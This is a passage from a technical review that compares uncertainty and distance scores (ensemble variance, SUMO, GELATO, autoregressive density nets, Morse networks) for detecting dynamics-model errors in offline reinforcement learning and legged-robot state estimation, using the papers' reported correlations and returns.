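The first four penalties score similarly. Ensemble standard deviation, which combines predicted variance with disagreement, is at most 0.08 ahead of maximum predicted variance. This is encouraging for single-model scores, but it doesn't show that one network's variance would do as well, because the maximum is over seven networks. Lu and colleagues also varied the number of networks. The best number depended on the robot, the dataset and the penalty, and adding networks sometimes lowered the correlation.

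On HalfCheetah, the correlation of every useful penalty fell by about 0.2 between transfer and replay. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers still need penalties that detect the kind of error offline learning produces. The correlation could be lower still in a working agent. The replayed policies were trained without a penalty, so nothing steered them towards transitions with low scores. Training with a penalty favors low-scoring transitions where the model overestimates the reward, and these weaken the correlation.

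The two likelihood-based penalties are close to useless on HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suggest that log-likelihoods are too sensitive to the exact shape of each network's predicted distribution, and that leave-one-out divergence suits the smaller datasets of online learning, which it was designed for. For example, suppose two networks' mean predictions differ by 0.1. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.01, a state at the first network's mean has a log-likelihood 50 lower under the second network than under the first. If both predict a standard deviation of 1, the difference is only 0.005. The same disagreement therefore produces a far larger score where the predicted distributions are narrow, even though those predictions may well be the more accurate ones.

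Lu and colleagues also measured error in the transfer test by the negative log-likelihood of the recorded next state under the model. Ensemble standard deviation had rank correlations with this measure of 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Hopper. These correlations are less informative than they look, because the model's predicted spread is used to compute both the score and the negative log-likelihood, which makes part of the agreement automatic.

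### Large errors and points far from the data

A stopping rule has to catch the worst predictions, and a correlation over all transitions is only an indirect measure of that. Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well each penalty detected the largest errors in the replayed rollouts. They then repeated the test with a different target, the distance from each state and action to the nearest recorded pair, to see how well the same penalties detected the most distant inputs. These are the results for ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots:

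| Cutoff percentile | Area under ROC curve, large errors | Area under ROC curve, distant points | Average precision, large errors | Average precision, distant points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 95th | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 99th | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

At the 90th percentile, a transition with a large error has a higher score than an ordinary one 90% of the time, while a distant point has a higher score than a closer one only 79% of the time. The two rates are nearly equal at the 99th percentile, so the ensemble mostly misses points that are moderately far from the data and does much better on the most distant ones. A random score would have an average precision of about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 at the three cutoffs.

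The two areas under the curve differ even though both tests use the same scores, so the most distant tenth of inputs can't be exactly the tenth with the largest errors. These figures can't show how much the two groups differ. The likelihood-based penalties have the opposite pattern. At the 90th percentile, log-likelihood variance has an area of 0.74 for distant points and 0.66 for large errors, and leave-one-out divergence has 0.68 and 0.59. A score can evidently be better at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding wrong predictions.

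Lu and colleagues give two explanations for the misses. One is feature collapse, which could keep the networks from disagreeing about a distant input. The other is that the model has learned dynamics that hold beyond its data, in which case a low score far from the data is correct. They think the second explanation may help explain why model-based methods succeed, since a policy can then train on unfamiliar but accurate transitions. The difference matters for safety, because under feature collapse the model could be wrong at those points without warning. Telling the two apart would require checking the model's errors at distant points with low scores.

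A Hopper rollout in the paper's appendix shows both mismatches. At one point the predicted next state is wrong even though the state and action closely resemble the training data, and at another the predictions are accurate even though the rollout is far from the data. The accurate stretch is consistent with the Lipschitz argument, which allows small errors far from the data. The wrong prediction near the data is a bigger problem for a distance score, which would miss it. Under the same argument, either the model is also wrong at the neighboring recorded pairs, or its error changes very steeply between them and the new input.

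A distance score could also rise too late to warn of a bad prediction. Lu and colleagues observed that stretches far from the data tend to follow spikes in dynamics error, which makes sense because a bad prediction can throw the rollout into a state unlike any in the data. The score would then be low when the model made its mistake and high only afterwards, when the predictions might be accurate again. Ending simulated rollouts when the score is high would still remove the strange states that follow a mistake.

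These observations come from plots of a few rollouts. Lu and colleagues computed distance and dynamics error for the same transitions, but they report no correlation between the two in the main text or appendices. A correlation pooled over all steps would probably be positive anyway, because the median distance and median error both rise during a rollout. Their distance also uses no rescaling, and one with better-chosen units could track the error more closely.

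### The negative result in COMBO

*COMBO* is more pessimistic about uncertainty scores, and its algorithm doesn't use one. During training, the algorithm lowers the learned values of states and actions from the model's rollouts and raises the values of those in the recorded data. It earned more reward than penalty-based methods on tasks that require behavior absent from the data. To find out why, the paper compares maximum predicted variance with the model's true error on two of these tasks. In one, the recordings show a HalfCheetah running, and the new policy has to make it jump as high as possible. In the other, a four-legged ant has to run at an angle of 30 degrees to its recorded direction.

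For each task, *COMBO* plots the error against the predicted variance with a fitted straight line, and concludes that the penalty cannot predict the error accurately. It gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the true error. The plots show only predicted variance, so they are not evidence that disagreement among the networks is unreliable.

This result conflicts less with Lu and colleagues' findings than it seems to. In their replay tests, the same penalty had a linear correlation with error of only 0.42 on HalfCheetah and 0.48 on Hopper, although its rank correlations were 0.58 and 0.73. With a correlation of 0.42, a straight line accounts for about 18% of the variation in error (0.42²), so the fit would look poor even though the score ranks errors fairly well. A few very large errors would make the plot look worse, because rescaling the errors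 to run from 0 to 1 would squeeze all the others towards zero. The tasks also differ, since jumping takes the HalfCheetah further from its recordings than running does, and the correlation may really be lower there. Without a coefficient from *COMBO*, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from using a straight-line fit.

*COMBO* also suggests that inaccurate uncertainty estimates might be the major reason penalty-based methods did worse. On the jumping task, *COMBO*'s average return was 5,309, against 4,017 for *MOPO*, which uses maximum predicted variance as its penalty. But when *MOPO* replaced this penalty with the model's true error, its return on the task fell slightly, to 3,819. Unless the true error needed a different weight λ, even a perfect uncertainty score would not have raised *MOPO*'s return to *COMBO*'s. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, using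 the true error raised the return from 6,406 to 6,984, so a better score could have helped there, but only modestly.

### When tuning chose a penalty with a lower correlation

Lu and colleagues then tuned the offline algorithm separately for 12 datasets, four each for Hopper, HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker. An automatic search chose the penalty, its weight λ, the rollout length and the number of networks. It chose ensemble standard deviation for six datasets and ensemble variance for three, which is consistent with their higher correlations with the error. For the other three it chose maximum predicted variance, which had a lower rank correlation with the error on both robots for which Lu and colleagues measured it.

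Their explanation is that maximum predicted variance has fewer extreme values than the other penalties. On the Hopper rollouts, its excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are (0 for a Gaussian), was 2.9, compared with 9.1 for ensemble standard deviation and 25.4 for ensemble variance. Extreme values matter when an algorithm subtracts λU from the reward, because the same λ applies to every transition. If a few scores are enormous, a λ that penalizes ordinary transitions sensibly will make the penalty far larger than the reward on those few, while reducing λ to fix this will leave the other transitions with almost no penalty.

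A comparison between ensemble standard deviation and ensemble variance supports this. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the two rank transitions almost identically and differ mainly in shape. Yet variance never achieved high returns in the Hopper experiments, while on HalfCheetah it gave much better results than standard deviation. Evidently the less extreme shape is not always better. The choices for individual datasets are weaker evidence, because the search changed all four settings together and ran each combination with a single random seed.

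With the tuned settings, the average return over the 12 datasets was 65.2, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Lu and colleagues got 34.2 when they ran *MOPO* with its original settings, and *COMBO* averaged 64.1. So a method that relies on ensemble uncertainty can match one that avoids it. But the comparison favors the tuned method, because the search for its settings appears to have used rewards from the simulator, while *COMBO*'s settings were chosen from the recorded data alone.

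A stopping rule depends only on the order of the scores, so the fact that tuning selected maximum predicted variance on three datasets is no reason to prefer it for deciding when to stop. The rank correlations and detection results are better evidence for that choice.

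## Nearest-neighbour distance tested by replay in a simulator

Lu and colleagues computed each replayed transition's distance to the data but didn't report how well it correlated with the error. Qiao and colleagues reported the correlation for their own distance score, SUMO. Over 15 D4RL datasets, its rank correlation with the true error averaged 0.83, against about 0.70 for two ensemble penalties. But SUMO's distance includes the model's predicted next state, and when they left that out on six of the datasets, the average fell from 0.83 to about 0.63, below both ensemble penalties.

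### From cross entropy to a distance

The derivation starts from the cross entropy between the model's distribution of next states, P̂, and the true one, P:

H(P̂, P) = −Σ P̂(s′|s, a) log P(s′|s, a).

This is large when the model expects next states that the real system rarely produces. P is unknown, so Qiao and colleagues replace it with an estimate from the recorded transitions. Suppose the k-th nearest of m recorded points lies at distance R from a point x. A ball of radius R around x then contains k of the m points, and the density at x is roughly k/m divided by the ball's volume. In d dimensions the volume is proportional to Rᵈ, so

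−log(density) ≈ d log R + constant.

Since d and the constant are the same for every point, log R puts points in the same order as the estimated density does, with the rarest first. The final score uses only the single nearest transition and treats the predicted next state ŝ′ as the only one the model expects. It also adds 1 to the distance, so that the score is never negative:

U(s, a, ŝ′) = log(1 + minᵢ ‖(s, a, ŝ′) − (sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ′)‖).

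Here (s, a, ŝ′) is the state, action and predicted next state joined into one vector. A predicted transition identical to a recorded one scores 0, and distances of 1, 10 and 100 give scores of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6. The logarithm doesn't change rank correlation, but it stops a few very distant transitions from dominating a reward penalty.

This derivation has a gap, because cross entropy depends on how probable the next state is given the state and action, while the neighbor search estimates how common all three are together. Since log p(s, a, s′) = log p(s, a) + log p(s′|s, a), the score also rises when the state and action are rare, even if the prediction is exactly right. That may not be a drawback in a warning signal, but it means SUMO estimates a form of negative log-density rather than the cross entropy.

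Qiao and colleagues also give a guarantee that a policy trained with the SUMO penalty earns at least as much reward as the policy that recorded the data, minus a multiple of the average score. The proof relies on a result from *MOPO*, which requires the score to be at least as large as the model's error everywhere. SUMO doesn't meet this requirement if the error is the distance between next states. If the model's prediction for a recorded state and action misses the recorded next state by e, the nearest recorded transition is at most e away from the predicted one, so the score is at most log(1 + e), which is less than e. Rescaling the score could fix this for errors of limited size, but only experiments can show whether the score is high where the model is wrong.

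### Results on 15 datasets

Qiao and colleagues checked 10,000 predicted transitions per dataset in the simulator. The transitions came from 100-step rollouts by a policy trained without a penalty. They used an ensemble of networks to reduce the error in predicting next states, so the errors in this test are those of an ensemble model, although SUMO itself doesn't require one.

The table gives rank correlations with the true error, averaged over five runs.

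| Dataset | Maximum predicted variance | Maximum pairwise difference | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Hopper random | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
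| Hopper medium | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hopper expert | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Walker2d medium | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d expert | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

SUMO ranks errors best on 11 of the 15 datasets. Maximum pairwise difference is best on Hopper random and Hopper medium-expert, and maximum predicted variance is best on Walker2d random and HalfCheetah expert. SUMO's rank correlation is 0.02 or 0.03 below the best score on these four datasets, and 0.08 to 0.22 above the next best on the other 11. Qiao and colleagues count 12 datasets in SUMO's favour because they include Walker2d random, where SUMO has the highest linear correlation. They also tested leave-one-out divergence,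 which was as poor here as in Lu and colleagues' tests, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.22.

The comparison leaves out ensemble standard deviation, the best penalty in Lu and colleagues' replay tests. It beat the two penalties in the table by 0.03 to 0.06 there, so including it would probably have reduced SUMO's average lead of 0.12 but not eliminated it.

For Hopper, the two teams got similar results for the same ensemble penalties. For HalfCheetah, both penalties scored 0.58 in Lu and colleagues' replay test but averaged 0.70 and 0.67 here. One likely reason is that Lu and colleagues kept only the policies that had most exploited the model, while this test used an ordinary unpenalized policy. SUMO's correlation might also be lower on rollouts by policies that exploit the model that much.

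The number of neighbors made little difference. The average rank correlation on six datasets was 0.83 with 1 neighbor, 0.82 with 5 and 0.81 with 10.

### The effect of including the predicted next state

To find out which parts of the list matter, Qiao and colleagues repeated the test on the medium and medium-expert datasets with one part left out. The table compares the averages with those of the ensemble penalties on the same six datasets.

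| Score | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance on state and predicted next state | 0.56 |
| Distance on state and action | 0.63 |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.69 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.70 |
| Distance on state, action and predicted next state | 0.83 |

Most people who say that a model should be less reliable far from its data mean distance measured on state and action. This score did better than both ensemble penalties on only one of the six datasets, Walker2d medium-expert (0.67, against 0.62 and 0.65).

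The full score correlates with the error partly by construction, because the predicted next state is used to compute both. Suppose a model receives a familiar state and action and predicts a joint velocity of 500 when the true value is 5. A recorded transition from almost the same state and action also has a next velocity of about 5. The prediction is about 495 away from both the true value and the recorded one, so the score and the error are both very large. A distance computed on state and action alone would be close to zero.

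The same reasoning applies to smaller mistakes. Let α be the distance from the current state and action to those of a recorded transition, and β the distance from the predicted next state to the recorded one. If the system has no noise and its true next state changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

β − Lα ≤ error ≤ β + Lα.

When α is close to zero, the error is about β, and so is the distance that SUMO measures to that transition. In effect, SUMO compares the prediction with the outcome of a similar recorded case. This is a good way to find errors, but the resulting high correlation is weak evidence that errors grow with distance from the data.

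It also makes the comparison with ensemble penalties uneven. In the training procedure that the test follows, the model picks one of its networks at random and draws the next state from that network's Gaussian. Two draws from the same state and action can have very different errors, but an ensemble penalty gives both the same score because it depends only on the state and action. SUMO's score also depends on the next state drawn. If the test rollouts used random draws too, some of SUMO's lead comes from this extra information. Distance on state and action alone is the fairer comparison because it also lacks that information, and the ensemble penalties perform better than it does.

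Absurd predictions can't fully explain the 0.83 correlation, because an absurd next state would also raise the distance on state and predicted next state, which has the lowest correlation in the table. If the model predicts what would have happened under another action, some recorded transition may match both the state and the predicted next state, and that distance will be small. Adding the action exposes the mismatch. Even so, the rise from 0.56 to 0.83 is surprisingly large, since the action adds only a few numbers between −1 and 1 to a list that already contains two full states.

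The SUMO test has no control that also uses the predicted next state but takes almost no computation, such as the size of the predicted step, ‖ŝ′ − s‖. If step size ranked errors nearly as well as SUMO, the neighbor search would add little. Singh controlled for step size when testing ensemble disagreement on the ANYmal robot and found that disagreement still carried information about the error.

How much this matters depends on when an agent needs the score. A robot with a dynamics model can compute ŝ′ before it moves, so it can use the full score to decide whether to act, and the relevant figure is 0.83. An agent without a dynamics model has only the state and action, so the figure is 0.63. None of the tested versions used the state alone, so there is no figure for a monitor that checks only whether the current state is familiar.

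### Correlation and return

Qiao and colleagues also put SUMO into *MOPO* in place of its own penalty, maximum predicted variance, and measured how much reward the resulting policies earned. The average return over the 15 datasets rose from 59.7 to 69.3, on the scale where 100 is an expert. It fell on four datasets:

| Dataset | Rank correlation, MOPO's penalty | Rank correlation, SUMO | Return, MOPO's penalty | Return, SUMO |
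|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.69 | 0.84 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.66 | 0.88 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 0.79 | 0.76 | 88.7 | 87.1 |
| Walker2d random | 0.75 | 0.73 | 13.1 | 11.4 |

On HalfCheetah expert and Walker2d random, SUMO ranks errors slightly less well, so a lower return is expected. On HalfCheetah medium and Walker2d medium-replay, it ranks them much better, but the policy's return is still lower. The Walker2d medium-replay result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the returns varied little between the five training runs (standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.6).

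On 13 of the 15 datasets, the score with the higher rank correlation also gave the higher return. But the size of the improvement in correlation barely predicted the size of the improvement in return, with a linear correlation between the two of only about 0.1 across the datasets. On Hopper medium-expert, for example, SUMO's rank correlation is only 0.04 higher than that of MOPO's penalty, but the return rose by 19 points.

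Differences in training may account for some of these gains. In the SUMO version of the algorithm, 90% of each training batch came from the recorded data. Qiao and colleagues chose this setting after finding that more recorded data raised the return on HalfCheetah medium-expert, but they ran the baselines with the default settings from the original papers. If MOPO's default uses less recorded data, part of the improvement may come from that difference rather than from the penalty.

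This setting also limits the penalty's effect, because the penalty applies only to the model's transitions, which make up the other 10% of the batch. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the researchers found that raising the penalty's weight λ from 1 to 10 hardly changed the return, so the return can't be a sensitive measure of how well the penalty tracks error.

The effect of SUMO also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah medium, replacing the original score with SUMO lowered the return of MOPO and of *MOReL*, an algorithm that penalizes transitions outside a known region. It raised the return from 69.2 to 82.1 in a modified MOReL that ends rollouts when the score passes a threshold, and from 75.1 to 84.3 in MOBILE, which has another ensemble-based penalty.

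*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* correlates measures of each model's one-step predictions with the return of the agent trained in that model. It attributes its best agents' performance to one-step uncertainty estimates that represent the true errors well. Together with the SUMO results, this makes it plausible that a more accurate score tends to improve the agent's return. But a higher return on a particular dataset is poor evidence that the score used tracks error, and several papers on distance scores offer no other evidence.

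### GELATO and distance in a learned space

Tennenholtz and Mannor measure distance inside a learned model rather than on raw states and actions. In their method, GELATO, an encoder network turns a state and action into a short code z, and a decoder network predicts the next state from the code. The straight-line distance between two codes is unreliable, they argue, because the codes can contain sharp discontinuities. They instead measure how much the decoder's output changes on the way from one code to the other. For a decoder f, the distance is the length of the shortest such path:

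d(z₁, z₂) = min over paths γ of ∫ ‖df(γ(t))/dt‖ dt,

where γ starts at z₁ and ends at z₂. Two codes are close if a path connects them along which the predicted next state barely changes.

The decoder outputs both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and changes in either one add length. The squared length of a small step is determined by the matrix

G(z) = Jμᵀ Jμ + Jσᵀ Jσ,

where Jμ and Jσ contain the slopes of the mean and the standard deviation with respect to the code. With a one-dimensional code and next state, if the mean has slope 3 and the standard deviation has slope 4, a step of length 1 in the code counts as √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the predicted standard deviation climbs steeply at the edge of the data, any path that leaves the data will be long. This is how the metric can assign a large distance to an unfamiliar input. The uncertainty score is the average distance to the k nearest recorded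 pairs.

Tennenholtz and Mannor train several decoders for GELATO and average G over them, so it isn't purely a single-model method. Disagreement between the decoders lengthens the distance because, for a given mean slope, the average squared slope is larger when the slopes differ. For example, two decoders with slopes of 1 and 3 have an average squared slope of 5, compared with 4 if both slopes are 2.

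In a small grid world with four rooms joined by narrow passages, the model learned from 10,000 random moves. Under the learned metric, the rooms farthest from a chosen cell were those that took the most passages to reach. Straight-line distance between codes did not reflect this properly, and straight-line distance between the cells' coordinates would be even worse, since it treats two cells on opposite sides of a wall as neighbors.

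The paper's experiments measured returns and plotted distances but never measured the model's error, although the paper says they show that ensembles and straight-line distances between codes don't necessarily capture that error. GELATO got higher returns than MOPO on seven of nine D4RL datasets, though often by less than the variation between training runs. It also got higher returns on eight of the nine than a version that used straight-line distance between codes. In simulated driving tasks, that straight-line version did much worse than the version with the learned metric. Finding the shortest paths made GELATO about five times slower than a version that used the decoder's variance.

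Qiao and colleagues later reported the error measurement in an appendix. They ran their replay test with GELATO's metric and with a count-based score, published by Kim and Oh in 2023, that estimates how often similar states and actions occur in the data.

| Dataset | Count-based score | GELATO's metric | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Hopper medium | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
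| Walker2d medium | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The 0.63 for distance on state and action may reflect a weakness in raw straight-line distance rather than in the idea that models are worse on unfamiliar inputs. The count-based score also describes only the state and action, yet it ranks errors as well as SUMO does and better than the ensemble penalties, which average about 0.70 on these datasets. GELATO's metric does well too, although its distances depend on what the decoders predict. Both results need replication, because they come from a single comparison by a competing team that gives few details of how it implemented the two scores.

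Hopper medium-expert is the only one of the six datasets on which GELATO's metric ranks errors less well than MOPO's penalty (a correlation of 0.70 against 0.71). It is also the only one on which GELATO's return was lower than MOPO's (574 against 1,063 in unscaled reward). The match is suggestive at best, since the correlations and returns come from different papers and a difference of 0.01 is tiny.

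### Geometric pessimism

Wanjari applies a distance penalty to an agent that has no dynamics model. The distance uses no learned features, despite the paper's term "embedding space", so it is close to the state-and-action version of SUMO, averaged over 10 neighbors. The paper reports returns and several medical measures, but not dynamics error or value error.

The penalty begins with the average distance Ũ(s, a) for every recorded pair. The 30% of pairs with the smallest distances get no penalty. For the rest, Wanjari subtracts the distance τ at that 30% mark and divides by a measure of spread, the median of |Ũ − τ|, to get a standardized score U. The agent then learns from the reward

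r − λU · (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)),

so the penalty is 1.25λ at U = 1 and 6.8λ at U = 4. The expression in brackets makes the penalty grow slightly faster than the distance.

The underlying algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), learns values only from recorded actions, and Wanjari computes all the penalties before training starts and stores them in a table. This makes the method fast, but also means training never scores an action missing from the data. The penalty lowers the agent's value estimates for rare recorded actions. It is hard to see how that tests whether distance identifies errors on unrecorded actions, which is the paper's stated motivation.

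On the medium-replay data for Hopper, the penalty raised IQL's average return from 80.1 to 98.9, and the standard deviation over five training runs fell from 21.8 to 5.3. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the return changed by less than 2 points. The Hopper result suggests that the penalty can stabilize training, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only five runs and the baseline varied so much. The gain could also have come from ignoring unusual and mostly poor recordings, whether or not the learned values were wrong for them.

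Wanjari also trains policies on hospital records of sepsis patients, where the action is a dose of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Nobody can test such a policy on patients, so Wanjari compares its choices with the clinicians'. With the penalty, overall agreement fell from 68.7% to 64.2%, while agreement in the last few steps of treatment rose from 75.0% to 86.4%. The average learned value of the policy's action minus that of the clinician's action rose from −0.017 to +0.014, which Wanjari interprets as an improvement on clinical practice. But this measure depends on the learned values, which may be wrong. The penalty also lowers the learned value of unusual clinician actions, so the difference could become positive without any improvement in treatment.

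## Density, predicted variance and Gaussian-process variance tested on held-out data

Researchers have compared distance scores directly with measured error, but they have done this less often for the other three single-model scores. Predicted variance was roughly the right size on held-out recordings of the Hopper robot, but the test did not measure whether it was higher where the errors were larger. Researchers have mostly judged density scores by the reward a policy earns. A short calculation shows that a Gaussian process's variance can be small where its error is large.

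### Predicted variance on Hopper

Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl argue that offline reinforcement learning doesn't need ensembles. In *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, they trained three kinds of dynamics model on D4RL's Hopper datasets. The first was a single network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 11 numbers in Hopper's state. The second was an ensemble of three such networks. The third was an autoregressive model, which predicts the 11 numbers one at a time and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones:

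p(s′ | s, a) = p₁(s′₁ | s, a) · p₂(s′₂ | s′₁, s, a) · … · p₁₁(s′₁₁ | s′₁, …, s′₁₀, s, a).

Each factor is a Gaussian from its own small network. The networks predict different numbers, so there is no disagreement between them to measure, and the model's predicted standard deviations are a single-model score.

The ordinary network treats the errors in the 11 numbers as independent, which is wrong when physics makes the numbers depend on each other. Suppose the second number is always twice the first, and the first has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary network predicts standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, so it assigns probability to combinations that can't occur. The autoregressive model predicts 0.1 for the first number and almost 0 for the second, because the first determines the second.

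This gives a better forecast, but it makes the uncertainty score depend on the order in which the model predicts the variables, which has no bearing on how uncertain the next state is. The penalty in these experiments is the overall size of the predicted standard deviations. In the example, that is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22, for the ordinary network and 0.1 for the autoregressive one. If the autoregressive model predicted the two numbers in the opposite order, its penalty would be 0.2.

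Benechehab and colleagues tested the models on a held-out tenth of each dataset. To check the size of the standard deviations, they calculated the share of each predicted distribution that lay below the recorded value. If the predicted distributions are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the shares and that of an even spread, so 0 is perfect. With Gaussian errors, standard deviations that are too large or too small by a factor of two give a KS of about 0.16, and a factor of three gives 0.24.

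The table compares KS with the return of a policy trained inside each model using MOPO's algorithm, where a return of 100 matches an expert. The researchers left out the single network on the medium-expert dataset to save computing time, because that dataset has two million steps.

| Dataset | KS, single network | KS, autoregressive | KS, ensemble | Return, single network | Return, autoregressive | Return, ensemble |
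|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.146 | 0.134 | 0.217 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.233 | 33.1 | 67.0 | 14.1 |
| Medium-replay | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.190 | 33.2 | 70.6 | 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | – | 0.059 | 0.227 | – | 64.2 | 32.1 |

The autoregressive model has the best calibration on every dataset, and the ensemble has the worst. Recorded values fell too often near the middle of the ensemble's forecasts, so its predicted errors were too large. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each network's variance is already about right, and that pooling the networks adds their disagreement to it.

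The autoregressive model's return equals the ensemble's on random and is at least twice as high on the other three datasets. These returns are averages over only three training runs, with 90% intervals of about ±20 on medium-replay and medium-expert. The ensemble also seems to have been weak. On the medium data, its predictions left 0.47% of the variance in the next state unexplained, compared with 0.02% for the single network. The squared error of an ensemble's average prediction can't exceed the average squared error of its members. So if the 0.47% refers to the average prediction, the ensemble's members were on average less accurate than the single network. The paper also quotes a return of 95.4 on the medium data for *MOReL*, which relies on ensemble disagreement.

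Benechehab and colleagues correlated KS with return to see which properties of a model matter for the policy. They reversed the sign of KS so that higher values mean better calibration. On the medium data, the rank correlation was 1.0 and the linear correlation 0.83. These figures appear to come from three models, and two unrelated measures would rank three models in the same order one time in six. On the random data, the values in the table give a rank correlation of −0.5, because the ensemble had the worst calibration and the highest return.

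Like coverage, KS doesn't measure whether the variance is higher where the error is higher. So the ensemble's poor KS doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' replay test on Hopper, where ensemble standard deviation ranked errors best.

The paper's second measure, based on the likelihood of the recorded next states, is more informative about this. A model gets a high likelihood by predicting small standard deviations where its errors are small and larger ones elsewhere. The autoregressive model had the highest likelihood on all four datasets, but accurate predictions also raise the likelihood, so this doesn't isolate the quality of the variance. The calculation also leaves out transitions to which the model gave almost no probability. These made up at most 4 in 10,000, but a stopping rule most needs to catch them because the model was confident and badly wrong. On medium-replay, the autoregressive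 model had 4 per 10,000 and the ensemble had 1.

The autoregressive model's advantage in calibration didn't last over longer predictions. Ten steps ahead, its KS was worse than the ensemble's on three of the four datasets. Benechehab and colleagues think that rare large errors, which hardly affect training on single steps, compound when the model predicts from its own output.

### Predicted variance on legged robots

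The held-out Hopper transitions come from the same policies as the training data. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang, 2026) tested networks on routes that the robots had not walked in training. Its network estimates a four-legged robot's current velocity, rather than its next state, from recent joint angles, joint velocities and motor torques. It can also output a variance with each estimate, which can be compared with the actual error.

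For the Vision60 robot, the network was trained on a single walk of about 75 metres in a room where motion-capture cameras measured the true velocity. Its errors were close to a Gaussian centred on zero on that walk, but clearly not Gaussian on a different walk, especially in the forward direction. Both walks were recorded in a laboratory, before any field test. Some of the change may be due to overfitting, and a second recording of the training route would show how much of it came from the new route.

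The researchers also used recordings of a Spot robot on ten indoor and outdoor routes, training on one of them. A filter combined the network's velocity estimates with motion-sensor readings to track the robot's position. One version of the filter used the network's predicted variance to set the weight given to each estimate. A second version used fixed limits on the velocity error, set from a separate recording. On a 234-metre route down stairs, the root-mean-square position error was 45.7 metres with predicted variance and 6.8 metres with fixed limits. On a 169-metre route over a bridge, the errors were 40.9 and 2.9 metres. The version with predicted variance was more accurate on three of the ten routes.

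The fixed limits were the same at every step, so they couldn't identify which velocity estimates were bad. They still worked better on the hardest routes, which suggests that the predicted variance was far too small there. Position error is only indirect evidence of this, because small velocity errors add up if they all point the same way. A steady error of 0.15 metres per second, if uncorrected, would shift the estimated position by about 40 metres over the 271-second stair route.

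Predicted variance in general handles steady errors of this kind poorly, because the network learns its variance from the errors left on the training data, which may average out to zero there even if they don't on new terrain. Kulkarni and colleagues simulated this by adding a constant velocity error, which the standard filter wasn't designed to handle. The filter's squared position error, measured relative to its own variance, averaged about 100, when it should have averaged 3. Fixed limits brought the average to between 1.9 and 4.0, so the filter's stated uncertainty was more accurate, although its position errors were slightly larger.

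### Density of the next state and density of the data

The "density nets" of Benechehab and colleagues model the density of the next state given the current state and action, whereas a density score uses the density of the recorded states and actions.

Uncertainty scores based on data density and on predicted variance can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a robot has pushed a puck in the same way a thousand times and it stopped in a different place each time. The data are dense at that push, so the density-based score is low, but the predicted distribution of stopping points is wide, so the variance-based score is high. For a push unlike any the robot has recorded, the data density is close to zero and the density-based score is high, but the network may still predict a very narrow range of stopping points, which would make the variance-based score low.

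One recent way to estimate data density is the Morse network. A neural network f converts a state and action x into a short code, and the density is

M(x) = exp(−λ‖f(x) − t‖²),

where t is a fixed target code and λ controls how quickly the density falls. M is 1 when the code equals the target and approaches 0 as it moves away. The uncertainty score is −log M(x), which is λ times the squared distance between the code and the target. Training moves the codes of recorded pairs towards the target and the codes of other pairs away from it.

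In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024) used this score with a single dynamics model. They made the "other pairs" by combining recorded states with random actions, so the network saw examples of unusual actions but never of unusual states. They acknowledge that the network extrapolates poorly to unseen states, and they end a simulated rollout before it goes too far from the data. To do this, they multiply the values of M from each step and stop when the product falls below a threshold (0.95 for the walking and hopping robots). If M is 0.99 at every step, the product is 0.951 after five steps and 0.941 after six, so the rollout ends at the sixth. Either many slightly unusual steps or one very unusual step can therefore end a rollout.

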